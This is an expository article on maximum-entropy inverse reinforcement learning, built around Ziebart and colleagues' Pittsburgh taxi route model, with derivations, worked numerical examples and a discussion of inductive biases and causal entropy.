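# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and the inductive biases it introduces

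## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring what reward someone is pursuing from a record of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), a designer specifies a reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Maximum-entropy IRL is one family of IRL methods. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model the route choices of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a later variant, suited to environments with randomness, as the most popular formulation of IRL.

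Writing a reward by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what a driver trades off: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They say they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well. Demonstrating good driving is easier, and recorded driving is plentiful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, a route-preference model for Google Maps. The model has 360 million parameters, was fitted to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

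### A driver choosing a route

Researchers usually pose the problem in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less, and a reward. In the Pittsburgh model, a state is a road segment and an action is a move from one segment to the next at an intersection. The model has over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. It is deterministic, so a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. If the model included ice or a bridge that sometimes closes, the same action could lead to different next states, each with some probability.

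A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A path, or trajectory, is a sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The probability of a path under a policy is the product of the probability of its starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each state that follows. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

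Nobody can learn a separate reward for each of 300,000 road segments from a few thousand trips, so Ziebart and colleagues describe a path by 22 feature counts: miles driven on each type of road, at each speed class and lane count, and the number of turns of each kind. They then assume that the reward is linear in those counts,

reward(path) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ₂₂f₂₂,

where the f's are the counts and the θ's are the weights that IRL has to find.

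Two features and three routes are enough to show the difficulties. Suppose a driver can get to work like this:

| Route | Motorway miles | Left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 2 |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 |
| Town | 0 | 6 |

The Shannon entropy of a distribution p, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how spread out the distribution is. A driver who always takes the same route has entropy 0. A driver who splits trips evenly between two routes has entropy log 2 (about 0.69), and one who splits them evenly among all three has entropy log 3 (about 1.10), the maximum for three routes.

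### Two ambiguities

Given an MDP without its reward and a set of demonstrated paths, the task is to find the reward that best explains the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with first noticing the problem that many rewards explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

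Ruling out the zero reward still leaves many rewards that fit. Suppose the driver takes the motorway route every day. That route is best if the driver gives a weight of 1 to motorway miles and 0 to left turns, but also if the weights are 0 and −1. The first pair describes a driver who likes motorways and the second a driver who dislikes left turns, yet both take the same route on this commute. So does a driver with any other pair of weights in which the left-turn weight is at most 2.5 times the motorway weight. In a new town where the motorway route has more left turns than the back roads, the first driver would still take the motorway and the second would take the back roads.

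Some differences among the rewards that fit the behaviour are harmless. As Gleave and Toyer note, multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy is optimal, and neither does adding certain terms that cancel out along a path. Other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many rewards still fit even when they assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy, so a shortage of data is not the only cause.

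The second ambiguity concerns the driver's behaviour. Suppose the driver now takes the motorway route on half the days and the town route on the other half, averaging 5 motorway miles and 4 left turns per trip. A driver who takes the mixed route every day has the same averages, and so does one who splits trips evenly among all three routes. Any share of trips on the mixed route gives these averages, as long as the other two routes divide the remainder equally. An observer who keeps only the average feature counts therefore cannot recover how often the driver takes each route, let alone the reward behind those choices.

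### How earlier methods broke the tie

Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, one that maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the next-best action, summed over all states. Doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the method must cap the size of the rewards. With this cap, the search is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. Ng and Russell call their criteria natural heuristics, a fair description because nothing in the data implies that the demonstrator's true reward makes these gaps large.

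Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the true reward and asked only for behaviour that is equally good. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of a policy π, meaning its expected discounted feature counts. If the reward is linear with weights w, the value of the policy is just w·μ(π). So if a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

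for every weight vector w of length at most 1. The learner does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, whatever that reward is, and nobody needs to know it.

Their algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops once the margin falls to ε. The output is a mixture of the collected policies, from which the learner draws one at random at the start of the trip and follows it to the end. Abbeel and Ng also show that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for k features and a failure probability of δ. With 22 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 5% of the largest possible return, the formula gives a worst-case figure of about 119,000 trips.

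The guarantee is only that the learner earns as much reward as the expert, so a learner that matches a driver's feature counts also loses as much reward to bad habits as the driver does. It also covers only rewards that the features can express. If the true reward has a part that the features miss, the learner can do worse than the expert, by an amount proportional to the largest missing piece. For example, if the driver dislikes passing a school on the mixed route and no feature records schools, alternating between motorway and town suits the driver better than taking the mixed route every day, although the feature counts are the same.

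Within its limits, the guarantee makes the second ambiguity irrelevant to performance, since all mixtures with matching feature counts get the same reward. But it doesn't help with prediction. Predicting which road the driver will take tomorrow requires a single distribution over routes, and many distributions match the feature counts. The algorithm returns one mixture, which depends on the policies its search happened to generate from a random starting policy.

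Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, took the idea of separation further, with the aim of teaching outdoor robots to plan routes. They look for small weights under which each demonstrated path earns more than every alternative by a margin, and they demand a wider margin over worse alternatives. A simple measure of "worse" is the number of places that the alternative visits and the teacher did not. Formally the weights should satisfy

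w·f(demonstrated path) + ζ ≥ w·f(path) + L(path) for every path,

where L is that measure, called the loss, and ζ is a slack variable that permits a violation in exchange for a penalty.

This runs into difficulty with the alternating driver. Under any weights, the mixed route's reward is halfway between those of the two demonstrated routes, so no reward can rank both of them above it. Ziebart and colleagues raise this objection to maximum-margin planning, which they say has significant drawbacks when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. They add that this happens often when people are imperfect or the model leaves out part of what they respond to.

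Maximum-margin planning still returns an answer in such cases because of its slack variables. For the alternating driver, if the loss treats the motorway and town routes alike and counts the mixed route as no larger an error than either, that answer is a weight of zero on everything, which is the degenerate reward again. Real data are less symmetrical. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, the routes the method predicted shared about 75% of their distance with the routes drivers took, so it did learn something, but it cannot give a probability for each route.

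### Least committed, relative to what

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method select one solution over others that fit the data equally well. One such bias favours rewards that create a large gap between the best and second-best actions, and another favours small weights with wide margins. Every method for inferring a reward needs some bias, because the demonstrations alone do not determine the reward.

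Ziebart and colleagues adopted the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Their method chooses the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the demonstrated feature averages. In a deterministic MDP, the probability of a path under this distribution grows exponentially with its reward. They describe the distribution as "no more committed to any particular path" than the feature averages require. For the alternating driver, it assigns a third of the trips to each route.

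That answer is already a substantive claim, because it predicts the mixed route on a third of days although the driver never took it. Any weights that rate all three routes equally produce this prediction, including weights of zero, so on this example the method gives a definite prediction but recovers no more of a reward than maximum-margin planning does.

Gleave and Toyer give a reasonable argument for this choice, based on a game. A forecaster announces probabilities, and an adversary chooses the true distribution from those consistent with the data. The forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happens. The maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected loss in the worst case. If the forecaster assigns a third to each route, the loss is log 3 whatever the adversary does. A forecaster who copies the observed half-and-half split has a smaller loss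 if the driver keeps alternating, but an infinite loss the first time the driver takes the mixed route. The maximum-entropy rule is therefore cautious, but real drivers are not adversaries, and this caution leads to a larger loss when the observed pattern is the true one.

The game also shows that the rule assumes a list of possible outcomes over which to spread the probability. The result depends on what those outcomes are, as an example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. Three equally rewarding routes join two points, and two of the routes share their first stretch. Spreading probability evenly over whole paths gives each route a third. Spreading it evenly over the choices at each junction gives the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each. This second model also gives different probabilities for the return journey, where the roads branch differently.

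Ziebart's team favoured paths mainly because, under the junction-by-junction model, the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable one. But counting by paths also depends on the map. Suppose a cartographer splits the mixed route in two, according to which side of a petrol station the driver passes, without changing the miles or the turns. There are now four paths, each with a maximum-entropy probability of a quarter, so the predicted share of trips on the mixed route rises from a third to a half even though nothing about the driver has changed. A distribution is "least committed" only relative to a chosen set of alternatives, and the choice of that set is part of the inductive bias.

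### Maximum-entropy IRL and maximum-entropy RL

The phrase "maximum entropy" also names a way of training agents when the reward is already known. Maximum-entropy RL looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for random actions:

E( Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ),

where H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of the action probabilities in the current state and α, the entropy coefficient, sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. Without the bonus the best policy is generally deterministic, as Rawat and Rust explain, and an agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never find out that another was better. The bonus keeps every action in play.

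Maximum-entropy IRL starts with demonstrations and no reward. In the version that Gleave and Toyer derive, fitting alternates between two steps. The inner step runs maximum-entropy RL, holding the reward weights fixed and finding the policy that maximises reward plus entropy. The outer step compares that policy's feature counts with the demonstrator's and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The entropy bonus has a fixed weight of 1 instead of a coefficient α. Dividing the whole objective by α leaves the best policy unchanged, so fitting can rescale the reward weights instead of changing α.

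An engineer who trains a robot with an entropy bonus picks α to suit the training. In IRL, the bonus is instead part of a model of the demonstrator. The model treats departures from the best route as random mistakes, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under it. Most measurements of the bias come from maximum-entropy RL with a given reward. For IRL, they are evidence about the inner step, where the entropy bonus affects which policy is selected for given weights, but not about which weights the outer step will find.

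## Fitting Ziebart's maximum-entropy model

Fitting Ziebart and colleagues' model means finding the feature weights that make its average feature counts equal the drivers'. The derivation here assumes a deterministic environment. In 2008, they had only an approximation for environments with randomness.

### From matched averages to a reward

Suppose a driver can choose among finitely many paths. Let p(ζ) be the probability of path ζ, f(ζ) its list of feature counts, and f̄ the average of those lists over the demonstrated trips. Among all distributions that satisfy

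Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) = f̄ and Σ p(ζ) = 1,

the method looks for the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ).

Lagrange multipliers handle the constraints by putting a price on each of them. With a price θⱼ for each feature and a price λ for the total probability, the quantity to maximise becomes

−Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ) + θ·(Σ p(ζ) f(ζ) − f̄) + λ(Σ p(ζ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(ζ) is zero:

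−log p(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(ζ) gives exp(θ·f(ζ)) times a constant that is the same for every path. Since the probabilities must add to one,

p(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ)).

Z is the partition function, a sum over all paths. Two paths with the same θ·f are equally probable, and each extra unit of θ·f makes a path e (about 2.72) times as probable.

To see that this really is the maximum, take any other distribution q with the same feature averages. Under the solution, log p(ζ) equals θ·f(ζ) − log Z, so its average depends only on the feature averages and is the same under q as under p. It follows that

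H(p) − H(q) = Σ q(ζ) log( q(ζ)/p(ζ) ).

The right-hand side is the relative entropy (or Kullback–Leibler divergence) of q from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical, so the solution is unique.

The original problem contains no reward. The θ's enter as Lagrange multipliers on the constraints, and Ziebart's team interpreted them as reward weights. As multipliers, they have an exact meaning: if the observed average of feature j rises slightly, the highest attainable entropy changes by −θⱼ times the rise. A weight of zero means that matching this feature doesn't lower the highest attainable entropy, because the other constraints already produce the observed average. A weight of −0.8 on left turns also measures how much a driver dislikes them only if drivers choose paths with probabilities that grow exponentially with reward, which the derivation doesn't establish.

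### The same weights by maximum likelihood

Someone who is willing to assume that drivers choose this way can fit the weights more directly, by looking for the θ that makes the recorded trips most probable. The average log probability of the trips is

ℓ(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z(θ).

Differentiating log Z gives the model's expected feature counts, so the gradient is

∇ℓ(θ) = f̄ − Σ p(ζ) f(ζ),

or observed minus expected feature counts. It is zero exactly when the averages match, which is the constraint from the entropy problem. The two methods therefore find the same distribution.

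Fitting follows the gradient, lowering the weight on left turns if the drivers make fewer than the model predicts and raising it if they make more. The second derivative of ℓ is minus the covariance matrix of the feature counts, so ℓ is concave and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. Ziebart's team point out that rival models that assign probabilities action by action can have several local optima.

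Because ℓ depends on the trips only through f̄, the model can misdescribe a mixed group of drivers. If half the drivers avoid left turns however long the detour and the other half don't care, the fitted model describes a single driver who moderately dislikes left turns and chooses routes quite randomly.

The best weights can also be infinite. In *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) state that maximum entropy is equivalent to maximum likelihood, with the qualification that the solution may exist only as a limit. This happens in IRL when a feature never occurs in the demonstrations. The taxi model, for example, includes hard left turns as a feature. If no recorded trip contained a hard left but some alternative routes did, the gradient for that weight would be negative at every finite value, and fitting would push the weight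 down without limit.

### Three routes and one weight

An example with a single feature, the number of left turns, shows the whole procedure. Three routes lead to work, with 0, 1 and 2 left turns, and the recorded trips average 0.5 left turns. The distributions that match this average have shares (0.5 + t, 0.5 − 2t, t), where t is the two-turn route's share of the trips and can take any value from 0 to 0.25. At t = 0, the drivers split evenly between the first two routes, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). At t = 0.25, they never take the middle route, (0.75, 0, 0.25), and the entropy is 0.56 nats.

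Start with θ = 0. All three routes have probability 1/3, the expected number of left turns is 1, and the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Adding the gradient to θ again and again gives these steps:

| θ | Probabilities of the routes with 0, 1 and 2 left turns | Expected left turns | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | −0.500 |
| −0.500 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.680 | −0.180 |
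| −0.680 | 0.567, 0.287, 0.146 | 0.579 | −0.079 |
| −0.758 | 0.592, 0.278, 0.130 | 0.538 | −0.038 |
| … | | | |
| −0.834 | 0.616, 0.268, 0.116 | 0.500 | 0 |

With only one feature, we can solve for θ algebraically. If x = exp(θ), the expected number of left turns is (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²). Setting this to 0.5 gives 3x² + x − 1 = 0, so x ≈ 0.434 and θ = log x ≈ −0.834. Each additional left turn makes a route 0.434 times as probable.

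The solution has an entropy of 0.90 nats, compared with 0.69 for the equally good fit (0.5, 0.5, 0). The difference of 0.21 is the relative entropy from the formula above. It comes from giving 11.6% of trips to the two-turn route, which the drivers may never have taken. If they did split (0.5, 0.5, 0), the recorded averages don't show it, and the model is also off by almost 12 points on the no-turn route's share.

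More features would remove this error. If each route had its own feature, matching the averages would reproduce the observed shares exactly. But the weight on the unused route would then diverge to minus infinity, and the model couldn't predict anything about a new town. The entropy rule determines only what the features leave open, so the choice of features also determines how much the rule affects the model's predictions.

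### Adding up paths without listing them

A city has far too many routes to list, since two choices at each of 30 junctions give about a billion. But computing the gradient requires only the expected number of visits to each state, because the expected feature counts are each state's features multiplied by its expected visits, summed over all states. Ziebart and colleagues compute the visits in six steps, which they call Algorithm 1.

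The three routes are again a convenient test. The driver starts on road A and can go straight to the destination or turn left onto road B. From B, the driver can go straight to the destination or turn left onto road C, which leads there. Entering B or C takes one left turn, so each of these roads has reward θ, while A and the destination have reward 0.

The backward pass gives each state s a number Z(s), the sum of exponentiated rewards over all ways of continuing from s. Step 1 sets these numbers to 1. Step 2 repeats the following update N times:

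Z(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(reward(s)) Z(s′), and Z(s) = Σ Z(s, a).

The first sum runs over next states s′ and the second over actions a. In a deterministic environment, the first sum has a single term. At θ = −0.834, the value at the destination is still 1. The value is 0.434 × 1 = 0.434 for road C, 0.434 × (1 + 0.434) = 0.623 for road B, and 1 + 0.623 = 1.623 for road A, which is the partition function for the whole trip.

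Step 3 turns these sums into a policy, P(a | s) = Z(s, a)/Z(s). At A the driver goes straight with probability 1/1.623 = 0.616 and turns left with probability 0.384. At B these probabilities are 0.697 and 0.303. Multiplying the probabilities along each path reproduces the shares in the table, for example 0.384 × 0.303 = 0.116 for the two-turn route.

The forward pass follows the drivers through the network. Step 4 places all the probability on the starting state. Step 5 moves it along, one time step after another:

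Dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ Dₜ(s) P(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. (The published version of this step has the two states interchanged, apparently a slip.) Step 6 adds up the results over time to give the expected visits D(s). Road B gets 0.384 visits per trip and road C gets 0.116, which makes 0.5 left turns, as required. For weights that don't yet match, the shortfall or excess is the gradient. The outer loop adjusts θ and runs both passes again.

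Ordinary planning also works backwards, but it keeps only the best continuation from each state instead of adding them all up. The logarithm of Z(s) is the soft value of the state, which is the expected reward from there on plus the entropy of what the driver will do. At road A, the expected reward is −0.834 × 0.5 = −0.417 and the entropy is 0.901, which add up to 0.484, or log 1.623. So in a deterministic environment, the backward pass performs maximum-entropy RL, the inner step of the fitting.

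### When the partition function diverges

Z is always finite if paths have a maximum length or rewards are discounted. Trips that continue until the driver reaches a destination meet neither condition, and Ziebart's team note that Z can then be infinite even if every state before the destination has a negative reward.

Loops can make the sum diverge. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks and return to the same junction, at a cost of 0.5 per lap. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, and each contributes exp(−0.5n) to the sum. The total for n laps is therefore (2 × 0.607)ⁿ ≈ 1.21ⁿ, which grows with n because the number of paths increases faster than their individual weights shrink. The sum converges only if a lap costs more than log 2, or about 0.69.

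Ziebart's team states that if every demonstrated trip arrives after finitely many steps, the weights that solve the entropy problem must give a finite Z. However, Z can still be infinite at weights tried earlier in the search. On any network where a driver can return to the same road, θ = 0 gives an infinite Z, because each further lap creates another path that adds 1 to Z. Starting from zero worked in the example because its network has no loops.

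Algorithm 1 also makes the problem easy to miss, because it stops after N iterations and returns finite numbers whether or not the sum converges. Running it again with a larger N is a simple check. If the expected visits keep changing, either N was too small or the weights are in the region where Z diverges. Even the three-route network needs three iterations. After two, the value at road A is 1.87 instead of 1.62.

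Using one policy for all time steps also introduces error. If paths have a fixed length, the correct action probabilities depend on how many steps remain, which step 3 ignores. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Algorithm 1 only approximates the state frequencies, gives counterexamples with random transitions, and provides an exact algorithm. The approximation improves as N grows if the network is deterministic, the destination is absorbing (reaching it ends the trip), and Z converges.

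### Noisy averages and small weights

So far the weights had to reproduce the observed averages exactly. But f̄ comes from a sample, and another month of trips would give a somewhat different one. Dudík and colleagues warn that maximum-entropy models can badly overfit when they match sample averages exactly, especially with many features. Their remedy is to allow a tolerance βⱼ for each feature,

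|f̄ⱼ − expected count of feature j| ≤ βⱼ,

and then to maximise entropy as before.

The tolerance has a simple effect on the weights. If the model already comes within βⱼ of the observed average without using feature j, the constraint has no force and its price θⱼ is zero. Otherwise the model moves only as far as the edge of the permitted range, because going further would cost entropy for no reason. At that point, observed minus expected equals βⱼ or −βⱼ instead of zero. These are exactly the conditions for maximising

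ℓ(θ) − Σ βⱼ|θⱼ|.

An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. In Bayesian terms, it corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Dudík and Schapire (2006) derived guarantees for the L1 case in *Maximum entropy distribution estimation with generalized regularization*, and Ziebart's team cite that result for IRL.

With a tolerance of 0.1 in the left-turn example, the model may predict anything from 0.4 to 0.6 left turns. The fitted model predicts 0.6, the value closest to the 1.0 it would predict with no preference. The weight shrinks from −0.834 to −0.640, the probabilities become 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.97. With a tolerance of 0.5 or more, the weight is zero and left turns have no effect on the predicted probabilities. The penalty also keeps weights finite. If the drivers never turned left, a tolerance of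 0.1 would give a weight of about −2.4 instead of minus infinity.

The penalty adds a preference for rewards that depend on few features and have small weights, alongside the existing preference about behaviour. Small weights make the paths more nearly equal in probability, so a model fitted with a large penalty makes a driver look more erratic than a model fitted to the same driver with a small penalty.

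How large should the tolerance be? For n features scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and m independent samples, Dudík and colleagues show that

β = √( log(2n/δ) / 2m )

is wide enough to contain all the true averages with probability at least 1 − δ. With 22 features, 1,850 trips and δ = 0.05 this is 0.043. Ten times as many features would raise it only to 0.050. They also prove that, with this β, the fitted model's expected log loss exceeds that of any competing set of weights θ* by at most 2β times the sum of the absolute values in θ*. The guarantee is strongest when some reward with small weights predicts well. It says little about drivers who are nearly deterministic, since describing them takes large weights.

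The usual alternative, a penalty on squared weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior and shrinks weights without setting them to zero. Dudík and colleagues find that under a related penalty, on the length of the weight vector, adding irrelevant features can make the guarantee worsen with √n, compared with √(log n) for L1. They caution that performance in practice may be better than guaranteed.

The penalty also depends on the features' units. If all features share a single β, recording distances in kilometres instead of miles makes the distance counts 1.6 times as large and their weights proportionally smaller, which lightens the penalty on those weights. In their bird experiments, Dudík and colleagues removed this dependence by setting each feature's tolerance in proportion to its standard deviation in the sample.

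In the taxi study, the preference for small weights came from the optimiser. Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by an exponential of its gradient instead of adding the gradient to it, and they remark that this has an L1-type effect. Suppose two costs both start at 0.01 and their gradients stay at 0.5 and 0.1, with a step size of 1. Ten additive steps raise the costs to about 5 and 1, while ten multiplicative steps raise them to about 1.48 and 0.03. The multiplicative update therefore gives nearly all the weight to the feature with the stronger signal.

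Ziebart's team neither derive this effect nor compare their optimiser with another, so the effect's size in their study is unknown. It should probably disappear if fitting runs long enough, because the likelihood is concave. When the best weights are unique, any optimiser that can reach them will eventually find the same weights.

The best weights for the taxi features are not unique, though. The model counts the miles of each trip by road type, again by speed class, and again by number of lanes, and each set of counts adds up to the length of the trip. Adding a constant to the cost of every road type and subtracting it from the cost of every speed class therefore leaves the cost of every route, and so the predicted routes, unchanged. All such sets of weights fit the data equally well. Without an explicit penalty, the set returned depends on the optimiser's starting point and step size, so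 the fitted cost of "a mile of local road" partly reflects those settings.

### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

The data came from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose GPS traces over twelve weeks covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours. Ziebart's team matched the traces to the road network and split them into about 13,000 trips at points where a cab stopped for long enough. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. They fitted the 22 weights to 20% of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and kept the other 7,403 for testing.

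Each destination gives a slightly different MDP, in which the trip ends at that destination with no further penalty. The model uses one set of weights for all of them, assuming that a driver's dislike of left turns doesn't depend on where the passenger is going. It can therefore predict routes to places that were never destinations in the training data.

Given the start and end of each test trip, the researchers compared the model's most probable route with the one the driver took. They measured the average share of distance the two routes had in common and the share of trips in which at least 90% of the distance matched. For the two models that assign probabilities, they also measured the average log probability of the drivers' routes.

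| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based weights, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The action-based model, which chooses junction by junction, weighs each choice by the cost of the best route from there. The fourth row shows the results of using that model's learned weights to find the lowest-cost route. Ziebart's team report that maximum entropy beats the other models on every measure, and that the differences are significant at the 0.01 level.

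The margins are small, however. Maximum entropy matches about one percentage point more distance than the optimal route under the action-based weights. The share of trips it gets at least 90% right is 2.2 points higher, a difference of about 165 of the 7,403 test trips. With that many trips, even a modest difference can be statistically significant. Replacing travel time with learned weights of any kind made a larger difference. The optimal route under the action-based weights matches 5.4 points more distance than the fastest route.

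These two measures are also weak tests of the preference for entropy in the predicted behaviour. Under the maximum-entropy model, the most probable route is the one with the highest reward, so a standard deterministic route planner would find the same route from the same weights. The first two columns therefore test the weights, and only the log probability tests how the model distributes probability over routes.

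On that third measure the advantage looks much bigger. If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1.06 means that the maximum-entropy model gives a typical recorded route almost three times the probability that the action-based model does. Ziebart's team describe the figures in the text as averages over the training trips, but the caption of their table refers to withheld trips. This discrepancy probably matters little, because by a standard approximation, fitting 22 weights to 1,850 trips makes the training figure better than the test figure by about 22/1,850, or 0.01.

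The other, more serious complication is that the researchers fitted the model on a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" instead of all paths up to some length, to save time and limit loops. They don't specify how they chose the class or whether the action-based model had the same restriction. If that model still had to reserve probability for every turn at every junction, part of its deficit comes from having more routes to cover.

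The restriction can also change the recovered reward. If we remove the two-turn route from the earlier example, assuming no sensible driver would take it, two routes remain, and an average of 0.5 left turns means an even split between them. The fitted weight changes from −0.834 to zero, so we would now infer from the same trips that the driver doesn't mind turning left.

Ziebart's team present the learned costs in seconds, scaled so that motorway driving corresponds to 65 miles per hour. They also include a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds per road segment, which discourages routes with many short segments. Converting to seconds makes the costs easy to read but removes their overall size, which in this model represents how consistently drivers choose the cheaper route. Relative costs are enough to plan a route, but predicting how often drivers will take each road also requires the overall size.

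A model with probabilities can answer questions that a best route cannot. If a driver has gone from A to B so far, Bayes' rule gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B → destination) / Z(A → destination),

where each Z is a partition function for the trip between the two points. The ratio is small for destinations that the driver would not sensibly approach through B. In the researchers' example, a cab heading west quickly rules out the three eastern destinations, and prior frequencies do most of the work of deciding between the other two.

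Ziebart, Maas and colleagues soon extended the model. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* used data from 25 taxi drivers and took the driver's circumstances into account. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* reviews the results with time of day, accidents, construction and congestion added. The extended model matched 82.6% of distance, and at least 90% on 61.0% of trips, compared with 72.5% and 44.0% for travel time alone. Models that predict each turn from the frequencies of past turns matched about 62% and 30%. The baseline figures differ slightly from those of the first study, so the test trips were probably not identical. Still, the gain over the original model is nearly four percentage points of matched distance, several times the gap between maximum entropy and the best alternative with the same 22 features.

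The same review reports a preliminary test outside driving, using diaries of how 12,248 Americans spent a day. The maximum-entropy model needed 118.3 bits on average to encode a day's activities, compared with 122.6 for a model that predicts each activity from the previous one. The maximum-entropy model also had access to age, gender and time of day, so some or all of its advantage may come from this extra information.

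*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a later test on taxi trips in Porto, the 2008 algorithm did worse than a baseline that always takes the shortest path.

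## Choosing which randomness to maximise

In the Pittsburgh model, every turn leads to the intended road, so the only uncertainty about a path is what the driver will do. Most environments also have their own randomness, such as a bridge being shut or a robot's wheel slipping. The entropy of a path then comes from both the agent's choices and the environment, and anyone designing a method that maximises entropy must decide whether to count both.

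### Splitting the entropy of a path

By the chain rule, the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the entropies of its elements, each given the elements before it. Gleave and Toyer apply this rule to a path of states and actions. With a known starting state and no discounting, it gives

H(path) = Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) + Σₜ H(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum measures how unpredictable the environment is after each action. The second, called causal entropy, measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are given the state it can see. In a deterministic environment the first sum is zero, so maximising the total gives the same answer as maximising causal entropy alone.

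When transitions are random, an agent can raise the entropy of its path by choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes. Suppose a driver can take a tunnel, which is always open, or a bridge, which is closed on half of all days and then forces a detour. All outcomes are equally good. If the driver takes the bridge with probability p, the path entropy is the entropy of the choice plus p log 2 for the uncertainty about whether the bridge is open. Path entropy is highest at p = 2/3, where all three possible paths are equally likely, while causal entropy, which here is just the entropy of the choice, is highest at p = 1/2. Maximising path entropy therefore makes the driver favour the bridge only because it is unreliable. If the bridge were replaced by a road with eight equally likely outcomes, the driver would take that road on 8/9 of trips.

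Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened so far. The ordinary conditional entropy of the actions given all the states also conditions each action on states that come after it. A record of the states shows whether the driver crossed the river by tunnel or bridge, so the choice is certain once the states are known. The conditional entropy is therefore zero for every policy and cannot help to choose between them.

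### Random transitions in the 2008 model

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues handled random transitions by imagining that chance had settled everything in advance. Let o be a table that lists, for every state and action, which state will follow. Given o the environment is deterministic, and the usual exponential formula applies to the paths that o allows. Averaging over the tables gives

P(ζ) = Σₒ P(o) · exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ, o),

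where the sum covers only the tables compatible with path ζ. This average is generally intractable, so they replaced it with

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ) · Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The approximation multiplies the exponentiated reward of a path by the probability of the transitions along it. It assumes that the randomness of transitions has little effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every table of action outcomes. The taxi results don't depend on this approximation.

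Gleave and Toyer use a small example, RiskyPath, to show what can go wrong. They simplified it from one in Ziebart's doctoral thesis. An agent can take a sure route to a goal with reward 1, passing through one intermediate state, or try a shortcut that leads straight to the goal half the time and to a state with reward −100 otherwise. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward should avoid it.

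Without discounting, the approximate path model gives the sure route a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.72. The shortcut's weight is ½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.36, nearly all of it from the lucky outcome, so the model assigns the shortcut a third of the trips. Making the bad outcome worth −1,000,000 instead of −100 barely changes these weights, because its exponentiated reward is already negligible. An agent that took the shortcut on a third of its trips would reach the bad state on a sixth of them and earn about −15.8 per trip on average.

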